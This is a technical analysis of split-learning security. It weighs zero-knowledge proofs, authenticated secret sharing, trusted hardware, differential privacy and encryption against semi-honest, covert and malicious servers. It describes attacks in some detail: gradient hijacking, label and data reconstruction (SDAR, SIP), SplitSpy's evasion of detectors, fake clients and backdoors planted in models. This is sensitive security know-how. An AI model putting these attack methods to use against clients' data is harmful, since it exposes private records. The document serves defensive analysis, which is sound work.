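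What a proof guarantees depends on the equation it covers, which specialists call the circuit. The circuit in *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* is

W′ = W + K · U

Here W and W′ are the old and new model values, K is a weight given to the participant, and U is the participant's update. W, W′ and K are public, and U is private. The proof shows that the sender knows a U that satisfies the equation.

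A server can find an update U that produces any new value, as long as K is not zero and U fits into the range of numbers the scheme allows. If W is 10 and K is 0.5, a new value of 13 requires U = 6, and a new value of −40 requires U = −100. The circuit does not contain the server's layers, the smashed data or the loss, so a hijacking server could compute its update from false gradients and still give a valid proof. The scheme's designers state that it guarantees honest forward and backward computation and protects against servers that manipulate gradients, but the circuit they describe does not establish this.

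The update is not secret either, because anyone who knows the three public values can compute U by subtracting and dividing. The designers acknowledge this possible privacy problem and have the participants encrypt their communication.

The design also assumes that two outside parties are trustworthy, one that generates the proofs and another that checks them. A client with access to a trusted party that sees the private values could ask it to recompute the gradient instead. The participants could generate the proofs themselves if they had enough computing power, but someone would still have to create the keys for the proof system, and that step also produces a secret that lets its holder fake proofs.

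The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images and circuits of 500 to 1,000 variables. The time per batch rose with the number of clients and the size of the circuit. A circuit for the whole calculation would be much larger. In the ResNet-18 setup of Cihangiroglu and colleagues, the server returns 4,096 gradient values per image, or 131,072 for a batch of 32, and a full proof would have to cover all of these and every layer that produced them.

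A complete proof for vanilla split learning would have to show that the server knows parameters φ and φ′ that match its two commitments, that the gradient it sent is the derivative of ℓ(*g*(Z), Y) with respect to Z, and that φ′ results from φ by the agreed update rule. The client already knows Z, Y and the gradient, so only the parameters have to stay hidden. Kanpak and colleagues cite recent zero-knowledge proofs of training as evidence that such verification has become feasible, and they suggest combining these proofs with CURE in future work. In CURE, the proof would have to cover calculations on encrypted numbers, which are much longer than the same calculations on unencrypted ones.

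When several clients take part in training, a valid proof of each step is not enough. Between an honest client's turns, the server trains its layers on other clients' smashed data. It could invent some of these clients, use their supposed data to steer φ wherever it liked, and still give a valid proof each time. Tajalli and colleagues used a pretend client of this kind in their backdoor attack. A protocol would therefore also have to establish that the other clients exist, for instance by requiring their signatures on the smashed data.

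### Secret sharing with checks

Proofs show that a server computed correctly on data it can see. Secret sharing hides the data from each server, and an added check can reveal when a server changes its share.

The previous section ended with two servers that held the gradient −2 as the shares 5 and −7. By sending 9 instead of 5, the first server turned the client's gradient into +2. To let the client detect this, the servers also hold shares of a tag, which is the hidden value times a secret key. Suppose the key is 4, so the tag is −8, and the servers hold it as 3 and −11. If the first server sends 9 and 3, the client gets the value 2 and the tag −8. The tag for 2 would be 8, so the client notices the change. To escape detection, the server would have to add 16 to its share of the tag, but it can't calculate this number without the key.

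Real protocols use keys from a huge range, so guessing practically never succeeds. The tags carry over to sums automatically, and the servers can multiply using random numbers prepared and tagged in advance. This authenticated secret sharing makes the servers' computation on hidden numbers verifiable, so it provides both privacy and correctness as long as one server is honest.

#### What the check costs

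No one has reported the overhead of this check in a split-learning system, but a related task gives an idea of it. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) let the owner of a classifier and the owner of an image find out whether small changes to the image could change the classifier's answer, without either revealing its input to the other. Their protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, so they ran the same calculation in a general-purpose toolkit, once without and once with protection against malicious parties. The classifier was a network with five layers of 256 neurons that recognised handwritten digits.

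| | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit, semi-honest | 183 seconds | 1.26 TB |
| Toolkit, malicious | 586 seconds | 10.88 TB |
| Specialised protocol, semi-honest | 4.3 seconds | 0.113 GB |

Protection against malicious parties took 3.2 times as long and needed almost nine times as much traffic. These figures cover only the phase after the parties have their inputs, and exclude the work of preparing the tagged random numbers. Song and colleagues expect a specialised malicious version to be much more efficient than the toolkit's, but they have not built one.

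The factor may differ for training. If it were the same, the system that Khan, Budzys and Michalas built with function secret sharing would take about nine hours instead of 171 minutes for its run on handwritten digits.

#### Who the second party is

If a client secret-shares its data with only one server, the client has to act as the second party. It then has to process its shares for every server layer, which is roughly the work it wanted to hand over. To avoid this, the client needs at least two servers and has to trust that they do not collude.

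Multiparty protocols can tolerate malicious behaviour by all but one party. In *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that such systems are an order of magnitude slower than those with weaker security and guarantee only security with abort. Their own system adds a helper that prepares the random numbers and releases the results only after the checks have passed, so either everyone gets an output or nobody does. On local networks, it classified images 2.3 to 6.8 times as fast as the best earlier systems with comparable security, and its accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unprotected network's.

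The helper must be semi-honest and not collude with the other parties. So a client that adopts this design because it distrusts its server needs another company that it trusts to follow the protocol. Wang and colleagues tested only predictions with trained networks, so their speeds do not carry over to training.

With secret sharing, a client training a new network can easily fix the starting weights by drawing them itself and sending each server its shares. The servers then have no inputs of their own to substitute. This is an inference from the definition. This method does not help a client that wants to fine-tune a model that the server's owner keeps secret.

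### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. Through remote attestation, the chip signs a statement about the program running in this area. A client could check that the program is the agreed training code, with the agreed loss and starting weights, and then send encrypted data to the protected area. If the hardware works as designed, the server's operator can neither read the data nor change the gradients.

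Training a large network also requires graphics processors, which often lie outside the protected area. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem for predictions by designing a small trusted module that sits beside the graphics processor in each of two servers. They point out that attestation shows which code the module runs, but not that the untrusted processor used the right numbers or calculated correctly.

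The module therefore treats the graphics processor's results as unverified. It generates the random numbers and keys itself, gives the processor only tagged shares, and checks every value that the servers reveal to each other. It copies or seals the data before each check so that the operator cannot swap them afterward. It also never uses the same mask twice, because reuse would reveal the difference between the hidden values.

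Xue and colleagues prove security with abort against an operator who controls one of the two servers, provided that both modules remain intact. They estimate from a performance model that a prediction with BERT-Base, a mid-sized language model, takes 3.83 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds for an earlier design that assumes semi-honest operators. Across the tasks they modelled, predictions take 2.5 to 3.5 times as long with the added protection on a local network.

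The proof excludes physical attacks on the modules. In split learning, the suspected attacker often owns the machine and can open it, measure its power use or connect equipment to it, so the client has to worry about these attacks. Other attacks on trusted hardware use side channels such as memory access patterns, and Sander and Eisenbarth note in *SILENZIO* (2025) that researchers have often succeeded with them. Xue and colleagues describe their design as moving trust instead of removing it.

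A client that trusts the chip has less reason to split the network. It could send its encrypted records to the protected area and train every layer there. Splitting would then mainly be a backup in case the hardware fails.

### Privacy that does not depend on the server

Proofs, tags and attestation aim to make the server follow the protocol. A client can also limit what it sends so that its privacy does not depend on the server's behaviour, and accept that the server may ruin the model.

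#### Noise on the smashed data

Differential privacy gives a guarantee of this kind. The client turns a record x into a noisy message M(x) such that, for any other possible record x′ and any set S of messages,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The numbers ε and δ measure how much the message can leak. If ε is 1, δ is tiny, and the server initially considers two records equally likely, then after seeing the message it can be at most about 73% sure which one the client has. No later calculation can weaken this guarantee, so it holds whatever auxiliary data the server has and whatever it does with the message.

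The client needs a lot of noise to achieve this. It first shrinks each record's smashed data, treated as a vector, to a length of at most 1, so that two records differ by at most 2. A standard formula for normally distributed noise then gives a standard deviation of

2 · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each number sent has a standard deviation of about 9.7. For 4,096 numbers, the noise vector has a length of about 620, while the data vector has a length of at most 1. The server's layers would have to learn from patterns that show up only across a very large number of records. A larger ε requires less noise but gives a weaker privacy guarantee.

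Sending the same smashed data repeatedly weakens the protection further. If the client sends it in 100 passes, with fresh noise each time, the server can average the copies and reduce the noise to a tenth. Privacy accounting adds up the loss from each pass. The client could avoid the repeated losses by uploading its noisy data once and letting the server reuse it.

A malicious server can also exploit the fact that the client updates its layers using the server's gradients. Suppose the toy client has a = 3 and its secret record x is either 2 or 5. The server sends the gradient 100 for this record. With a step size of 0.01, a falls to 1 if x is 2 and to −2 if x is 5. If the next record is 1, the client's smashed data are 1 or −2, which it limits to −1. These are the two most distant values that the limit allows, so the noisy message about the next record also contains information about x, and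 every later message can add more. Privacy accounting that counts only each record's own message would miss this leak.

#### Noise on the weight updates

The client can close this gap by also adding noise to the updates to its own layers. Standard differentially private training algorithms do this by limiting each record's effect on the update and adding noise to the total, so the updated layers reveal little about any one record.

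On its own, this kind of noise does not protect the smashed data, because the client still runs its private record through its layers and sends the result unprotected. In 2022, Gawron and Stubbings tested the hijacking attack by Pasquini and colleagues against a client using such an algorithm, and the server reconstructed the client's data with low error at every privacy level they set. This does not contradict the theory, because the guarantee covers the weights and the server read the activations. A client that advertises training with differential privacy must therefore say whether it protects the weights or the activations.

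#### Layers that the server cannot train

The simplest defence against hijacking is to ignore the server's gradients. The client takes its first layers from a public model, or trains them on its own, and keeps them fixed during split learning. The client's toy parameter then stays at 3 whatever gradient the server sends, so the server cannot steer the client's layers. No record can leak through later changes to those layers either. The server also no longer needs to send the gradient at the cut, which halves the traffic there.

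Keeping the client's layers fixed defends against hijacking, which works by changing those layers. How much accuracy the client loses depends on how well the fixed layers suit its data.

Fixed layers help a passive attacker, however. If they come from a public model, the server has an exact copy and can train a decoder on it, as the SIP attack does with language models. The client therefore has to combine fixed layers with noise or encryption. Sander and Eisenbarth list three systems, PrivGD, HETAL and BlindTuner, in which the client extracts features with a public pre-trained model and sends them encrypted to a server that trains new layers on them. The server can neither read the features nor influence the client's layers.

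#### Encryption without a reply

SILENZIO, by Sander and Eisenbarth, goes further by letting the server train a whole network on encrypted data. The client encrypts its dataset and the starting weights, sends them once, and can go offline. After training, the server returns the encrypted weights, which the client decrypts. SILENZIO handles only simple networks of fully connected layers. It computes with integers of at most 8 bits, and its accuracy is similar to that of ordinary training.

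Sander and Eisenbarth assume a semi-honest server and state that their design cannot detect deviations. But the encryption should also keep the data private from a malicious server, because the client sends all its messages before the server can deviate. If the server ran a program on the encrypted records and the results looked noticeably different to it from those on encrypted junk, that program would break the encryption. This argument establishes privacy but not correctness, since the server can still return random weights or a model with a backdoor.

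The argument does not carry over directly to systems such as CURE, in which the client decrypts the server's output and responds to it. Kanpak and colleagues' proof swaps the client's messages for junk, which requires working out the remaining real messages without the secret key. This is possible with a semi-honest server, because its calculations are known. A malicious server can send any ciphertext it likes, and working out the client's response would require decrypting it. The assumption in their theorem does not cover an attacker who can get the client to decrypt such ciphertexts and respond. The protocol may still be private, but it would need a new proof.

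The client's reaction can reveal information even without a reply. Xue and colleagues describe selective failure, in which an attacker adds an error to a hidden number and watches whether the result changes. If the system tests whether x is below 0 and the attacker adds 1 to x, the result changes only if x lies between −1 and 0.

A server that trains on encrypted data could do the same with a whole model. It could have the encrypted calculation return random weights if the patient in the first record has a certain disease, and a properly trained model otherwise. The server would not see which model it had produced, but if the client complains, demands a refund or starts again, the operator learns the diagnosis. Each run can reveal one such fact. The client can prevent this by accepting and paying for every run, whether or not the model works.

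## Which kind of server should a client assume?

A security proof holds only for the kind of server it assumes, so a client has to judge how the operator is likely to behave. Most researchers on split learning assume a semi-honest server, but others assume a malicious one because the protocol gives the server so much power. The covert model lies between the two and probably describes many companies best. In this model, the server cheats only if clients are sufficiently unlikely to notice.

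### Reasons to assume a semi-honest server

Kanpak and colleagues call the semi-honest model the "most practical and widely accepted" assumption for split learning with homomorphic encryption. It lets them prove a security guarantee without adding the large amount of computation and traffic that protection against a malicious server would require. This view fits Song and colleagues' measurements on private image classification, where malicious security took 3.2 times as long as semi-honest security.

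A protocol's overhead determines whether a client can run it, but it isn't evidence of how the server will behave. Wide acceptance of the semi-honest assumption is only weak evidence that it holds, because most papers that adopt it prove nothing from it. The argument from overhead is strongest for a client that can run a protocol proven secure against a semi-honest server but nothing stronger. Such a proof rules out every passive attack, and passive attacks can recover images and text.

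Assuming a semi-honest server also strengthens the results of papers that attack split learning and weakens those of papers that defend it. Erdoğan and colleagues assumed a semi-honest server in UnSplit because it is a weak attacker, so a malicious server could run the same attack. A defence that holds against a semi-honest server may fail against a malicious one.

Contracts and reputation are another reason to expect a semi-honest server, because they deter deviation from the protocol better than they deter private analysis of the data. Hijacking leaves false gradients on the client's machine and often a useless model, while an operator who runs SDAR on stored activations leaves nothing for the client to find. An operator who honours the contract only where a breach could be discovered would follow the protocol but analyse the data in private, as a semi-honest server does. A client that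 relies on a contract should therefore still expect the operator to analyse its data.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues argue that passive reconstruction is "the primary practical threat" because clients can catch a server that hijacks the training, and they cite SplitGuard and the Gradients Scrutinizer as evidence. But Liu and colleagues describe an attack, SplitSpy, that gets around this kind of check. SplitSpy's server trains an honest model on the side and uses it to find the records with the largest prediction errors, which are probably the ones that SplitGuard labeled at random. It returns honest gradients for those records and hijacking gradients for the rest, so the client sees the difference it expects from an honest server.

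### Reasons to assume a malicious server

Pasquini and colleagues assume a malicious server because the server decides what the client's layers learn. They see no way to prevent this without rethinking the entire protocol. One can reply that a server's ability to cheat is not evidence that it does, and that a client can remove much of this ability by keeping its own layers fixed. Even then, the server can return a bad model.

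The client also has to consider who else might control the server. Khan and Michalas count compromised servers among the active attackers. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues note in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) that two or three employees can usually approve a change to a company's code, so a small group could collude. An intruder or a dishonest employee doesn't have the company's reputation to lose.

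But not every intruder can change the training. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that the honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, model represents an attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but may store and analyse everything the server receives. Someone who copies a database and leaves fits this description. To hijack the training, an intruder would have to change its code and keep the changed version running for about a thousand steps without the operator noticing. The risk of a break-in is therefore a reason to prepare for both kinds of attacker, and the semi-honest kind has the easier task.

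*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) assumes that the server may be more interested in the users' data than in training a model. A client that seriously suspects this should look for another operator. No one has built a split-learning system that guarantees both privacy and a correct model against a malicious server, so a client that insists on assuming a malicious server cannot currently use split learning. The assumption is still useful for judging a design, because a protocol that is secure against such a server does not depend on guesses about the operator.

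### A server that fears exposure

In the covert model, deterrence depends on who decides to cheat. The model seems to fit a large cloud provider, which has a lot to lose from exposure, but a dishonest employee may have less to lose. Suppose that stolen records are worth 1 to whoever sells them, and that the company would lose 99 if the theft were exposed but the employee only 3. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating and L is the loss from exposure. A detection rate of just over 1% therefore deters the company, but deterring the employee takes more than 25%.

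Boenisch and colleagues study a similar server in federated learning, which they call occasionally malicious. It cheats in a few rounds and behaves normally in the others, so the attack is hard to notice and the model remains useful. One malicious round can expose data from a chosen user. Hijacking in split learning takes many more steps, which gives clients more time to notice it and makes the covert assumption more plausible there.

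However, fear of exposure does not deter passive attacks, and an operator accused of hijacking can deny it because the client has no proof to show an outsider.

### How federated learning dealt with the question

According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), basic federated learning offers "an incomplete privacy story", because the model updates that clients send to the server can reveal private data. Developers responded with secure aggregation, a protocol that protects clients from an honest-but-curious server by showing it only the sum of many clients' updates.

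*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warned that clients must also trust the server to form these groups honestly, since it could simulate many fake clients. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues described an attack in which the server groups one real user with fake ones that all contribute zeros, so the sum is the real user's contribution. The user adds some noise, but too little to hide the contribution, because the amount is chosen on the assumption that many users add noise. Google researchers had already placed 189 fake clients in the training of the company's keyboard app, which showed that doing so is feasible. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves.

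Researchers continued to use both assumptions. *ULDP-FL* (2023) calls semi-honest servers a typical assumption for training across institutions, while *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a malicious server that alters the model it sends out. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) objects that practical systems require users to trust that the server "will not be compromised", and proposes a system that does not require this trust.

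Google changed its system with the goal of protecting users even from a malicious service provider (Daly et al., 2024). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes the result, which now trains models for Google's keyboard app. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. Protected hardware on the server can decrypt the data only for programs that Google has listed in a public log, and outsiders can inspect these programs. The operator sees only the programs' output, which includes noise added for differential privacy. Users now have to trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses. The largest models trained this way so far have had 10 million parameters.

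Split learning cannot simply copy either solution. Secure aggregation does not work because the server must process each record's activations separately and, as Pasquini and colleagues note, always knows which client sent them. The hardware solution leaves little computation to split between client and server, because Google moved the gradient computation from the phones to the server.

### What each protection offers

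The first of the table's four arrangements is plain U-shaped split learning, and the second adds a detector. "Encryption" is CURE, the system by Kanpak and colleagues. "Encryption with proofs" is CURE with a zero-knowledge proof for every server message, a combination nobody has built. Model integrity means that the client gets the model the agreed training would have produced.

"Proved" means that a theorem or the definition itself guarantees the property, "measured" means that experiments support it, and "absent" means that it has neither kind of support.

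| Arrangement | Property | Semi-honest server | Covert server | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split learning | Data confidentiality | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| | Label confidentiality | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| | Model integrity | Proved | Absent | Absent |
| With a detector | Data confidentiality | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| | Label confidentiality | Absent | Absent | Absent |
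| | Model integrity | Proved | Measured | Measured, for known attacks |
| Encryption | Data confidentiality | Proved, if the client encrypts the samples | Absent | Absent |
| | Label confidentiality | Proved | Absent | Absent |
| | Model integrity | Proved | Absent | Absent |
| Encryption with proofs | Data confidentiality | Proved, if the client encrypts the samples | Proved in principle, if the client encrypts the samples | Proved in principle, if the client encrypts the samples |
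| | Label confidentiality | Proved | Proved in principle | Proved in principle |
| | Model integrity | Proved | Proved in principle | Proved in principle |

Model integrity holds automatically in the semi-honest column, because a semi-honest server computes correctly by definition. Encryption makes the model slightly less accurate.

For encryption, "absent" means only that CURE's theorem does not cover a server that deviates from the protocol, not necessarily that the system has been broken. SILENZIO, in which the client never responds to the server, should protect confidentiality better, but not model integrity.

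The claim "proved in principle" depends on the compiler that Goldreich describes and on the protocol also fixing the loss, the architecture and the starting weights.

The covert and malicious columns differ only in the model integrity entries for detectors. So with today's protections, knowing that the operator fears exposure does not help a client that mainly wants to keep its data secret.

### Different assumptions for different properties

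A client can make one assumption about the server when protecting the model from corruption and another when protecting the confidentiality of its data. The server can corrupt the model only before the client receives it or while the server still runs part of it, so the client needs the operator to behave well only during that time. Confidentiality can fail at any time after the client has sent its data, and by then the operator may have changed its policies, gone bankrupt or had the records stolen.

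Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals the server's records. For sales figures that a company will publish in three months, the risk of theft before publication is about 0.5%. For a patient record that stays sensitive for 20 years, the risk over that period is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The semi-honest model fits a thief who steals the stored messages after training, because the thief can analyse them but can no longer change the training. A client whose data must stay secret for a long time therefore needs a security proof against a semi-honest server, even if it fully trusts the current operator. It may be reasonable for the same client to assume without proof that the operator will train the model correctly.

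Limiting how long the data remain readable also helps. In Google's new system, the decryption keys expire, so after a period such as 30 days even the approved programs can no longer read the uploads. Daly and colleagues (2026) say the system enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis. In plain split learning, the client can only ask the operator to delete the activations. Encryption protects stored data as long as nobody breaks the scheme or steals the client's key.

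### Hospitals that use a university's server

Several hospitals might train a network to classify scans on a university's server, the kind of arrangement Erdoğan and colleagues consider realistic. The hospitals know the university, have a contract with it, and can test the finished model on their own patients. The university has little to gain from a bad model. The hospitals can therefore reasonably assume a semi-honest server for model integrity, and those with graphics processors can also run a detector such as SplitOut.

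Confidentiality is still at risk. The researchers designed the network, so they know the architecture of the client's layers, and a medical faculty probably has similar scans of its own. SDAR needs these two conditions, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests it inferred 98.7% of the labels on CIFAR-10. Here the labels are diagnoses, which stay sensitive for decades. The hospitals may not be legally free to take this risk. Khan and Michalas name the European and American privacy rules, GDPR and HIPAA, as reasons why securing split learning is a legal duty, and Kanpak and colleagues note that regulation sometimes restricts the transfer of labels.

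The hospitals need encryption, but encrypting a whole image network is too slow. A more practical option is to combine encryption with fixed public layers so that the server trains only the last layers, as PrivGD, HETAL and BlindTuner do.

Other hospitals can also put a client's records at risk. *ULDP-FL* assumes that institutions do not collude because they are socially separate, which seems fair for hospitals. But an intruder who broke into both the server and one hospital's computer would know the layers that all the hospitals share. Pasquini and colleagues also showed that a malicious client can recover typical examples of other clients' records even if the server is honest.

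If the hospitals have the computing power to train the network themselves, they are cooperating only to combine their data. Federated learning with secure aggregation may suit them better than split learning.

### A company that fine-tunes a language model in the cloud

A company that wants to fine-tune a language model on its documents usually deals with a large provider that fears bad publicity. The covert model describes such a provider well, but adopting that model doesn't protect the documents from a passive attack such as SIP, which scored 0.76 out of 1 on undefended activations in Chen and colleagues' tests.

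The available protections are weak or impractical. MixGuard cut SIP's score to 0.04, but the gradient attacks still scored about 0.3, and only experiments support its protection. Homomorphic encryption is too slow. Kanpak and colleagues estimate 22 minutes per encrypted prediction for ResNet-20, and a model with seven billion parameters is about 25,000 times as large. The company usually cannot run SplitOut either.

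Compared with uploading the documents under a contract, plain split learning mainly adds protection against accidental disclosure. An employee of the provider who opens the wrong file sees only activations and would have to run an attack to recover the text. This may be enough for sales figures that will soon be public, but not for trade secrets or customers' records, for which the company should consider attested hardware or a smaller model on its own machines.

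The company also intends to use the finished model, so a backdoor would harm it directly. The provider could have planted one before the company became a customer, so even if the company can check every training step, it has to trust whoever made the model.

### Phones that run the operator's own app

Suppose a keyboard app uses split learning to train a model on what people type, and the company that runs the server also wrote the app. The main risk is that the phone runs whatever program the company installs on it. Neither "semi-honest" nor "malicious" describes this risk, because the definitions of secure computation protect an honest party, meaning one that runs the prescribed program.

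In the definition's terms, the adversary controls both parties. The simulator therefore has both parties' inputs, including the user's text, and can run the whole protocol by itself. Every protocol satisfies the definition in this case, even one that uploads the text exactly as typed, because no honest party is left to protect.

Assuming a malicious server does not help phone users, because the app itself would have to encrypt the data, check the server's proofs or watch for false gradients. The company that makes the app could leave these steps out or remove them in the next update. *No More Guessing* assumes that clients apply the model parameters they receive without checking them, and phone users have no practical way to do otherwise.

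The user needs someone other than the operator to write or check the app. The 2024 paper by Daly and colleagues calls it "possible but difficult" to verify which code runs on a device. In Google's old system, according to the 2026 paper, owners could inspect the code on their phones "with substantial effort" but could not check what the server did. Outside auditors can now use the public log to check the server's programs without owning a participating phone. But the phone's software still has to consult the log before uploading anything, and Google also supplies the keyboard app. Auditors therefore also have to establish that phones run the code that performs this check.

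Split learning can still protect phone users from people who can access the server but cannot change the app, such as an intruder or an employee with database access. The difference between semi-honest and malicious matters again for these attackers.

Hospitals and companies face a milder version of the problem if they install client software from the server's operator. Running it behind a firewall that allows only the agreed messages is not enough. In the ResNet-18 setup that Cihangiroglu and colleagues describe, the client sends 4,096 numbers for an image of 3,072, so malicious client software could copy the whole image into a message of the size the firewall expects. The hospital or company therefore has to read the code, have someone independent read it, or write its own.
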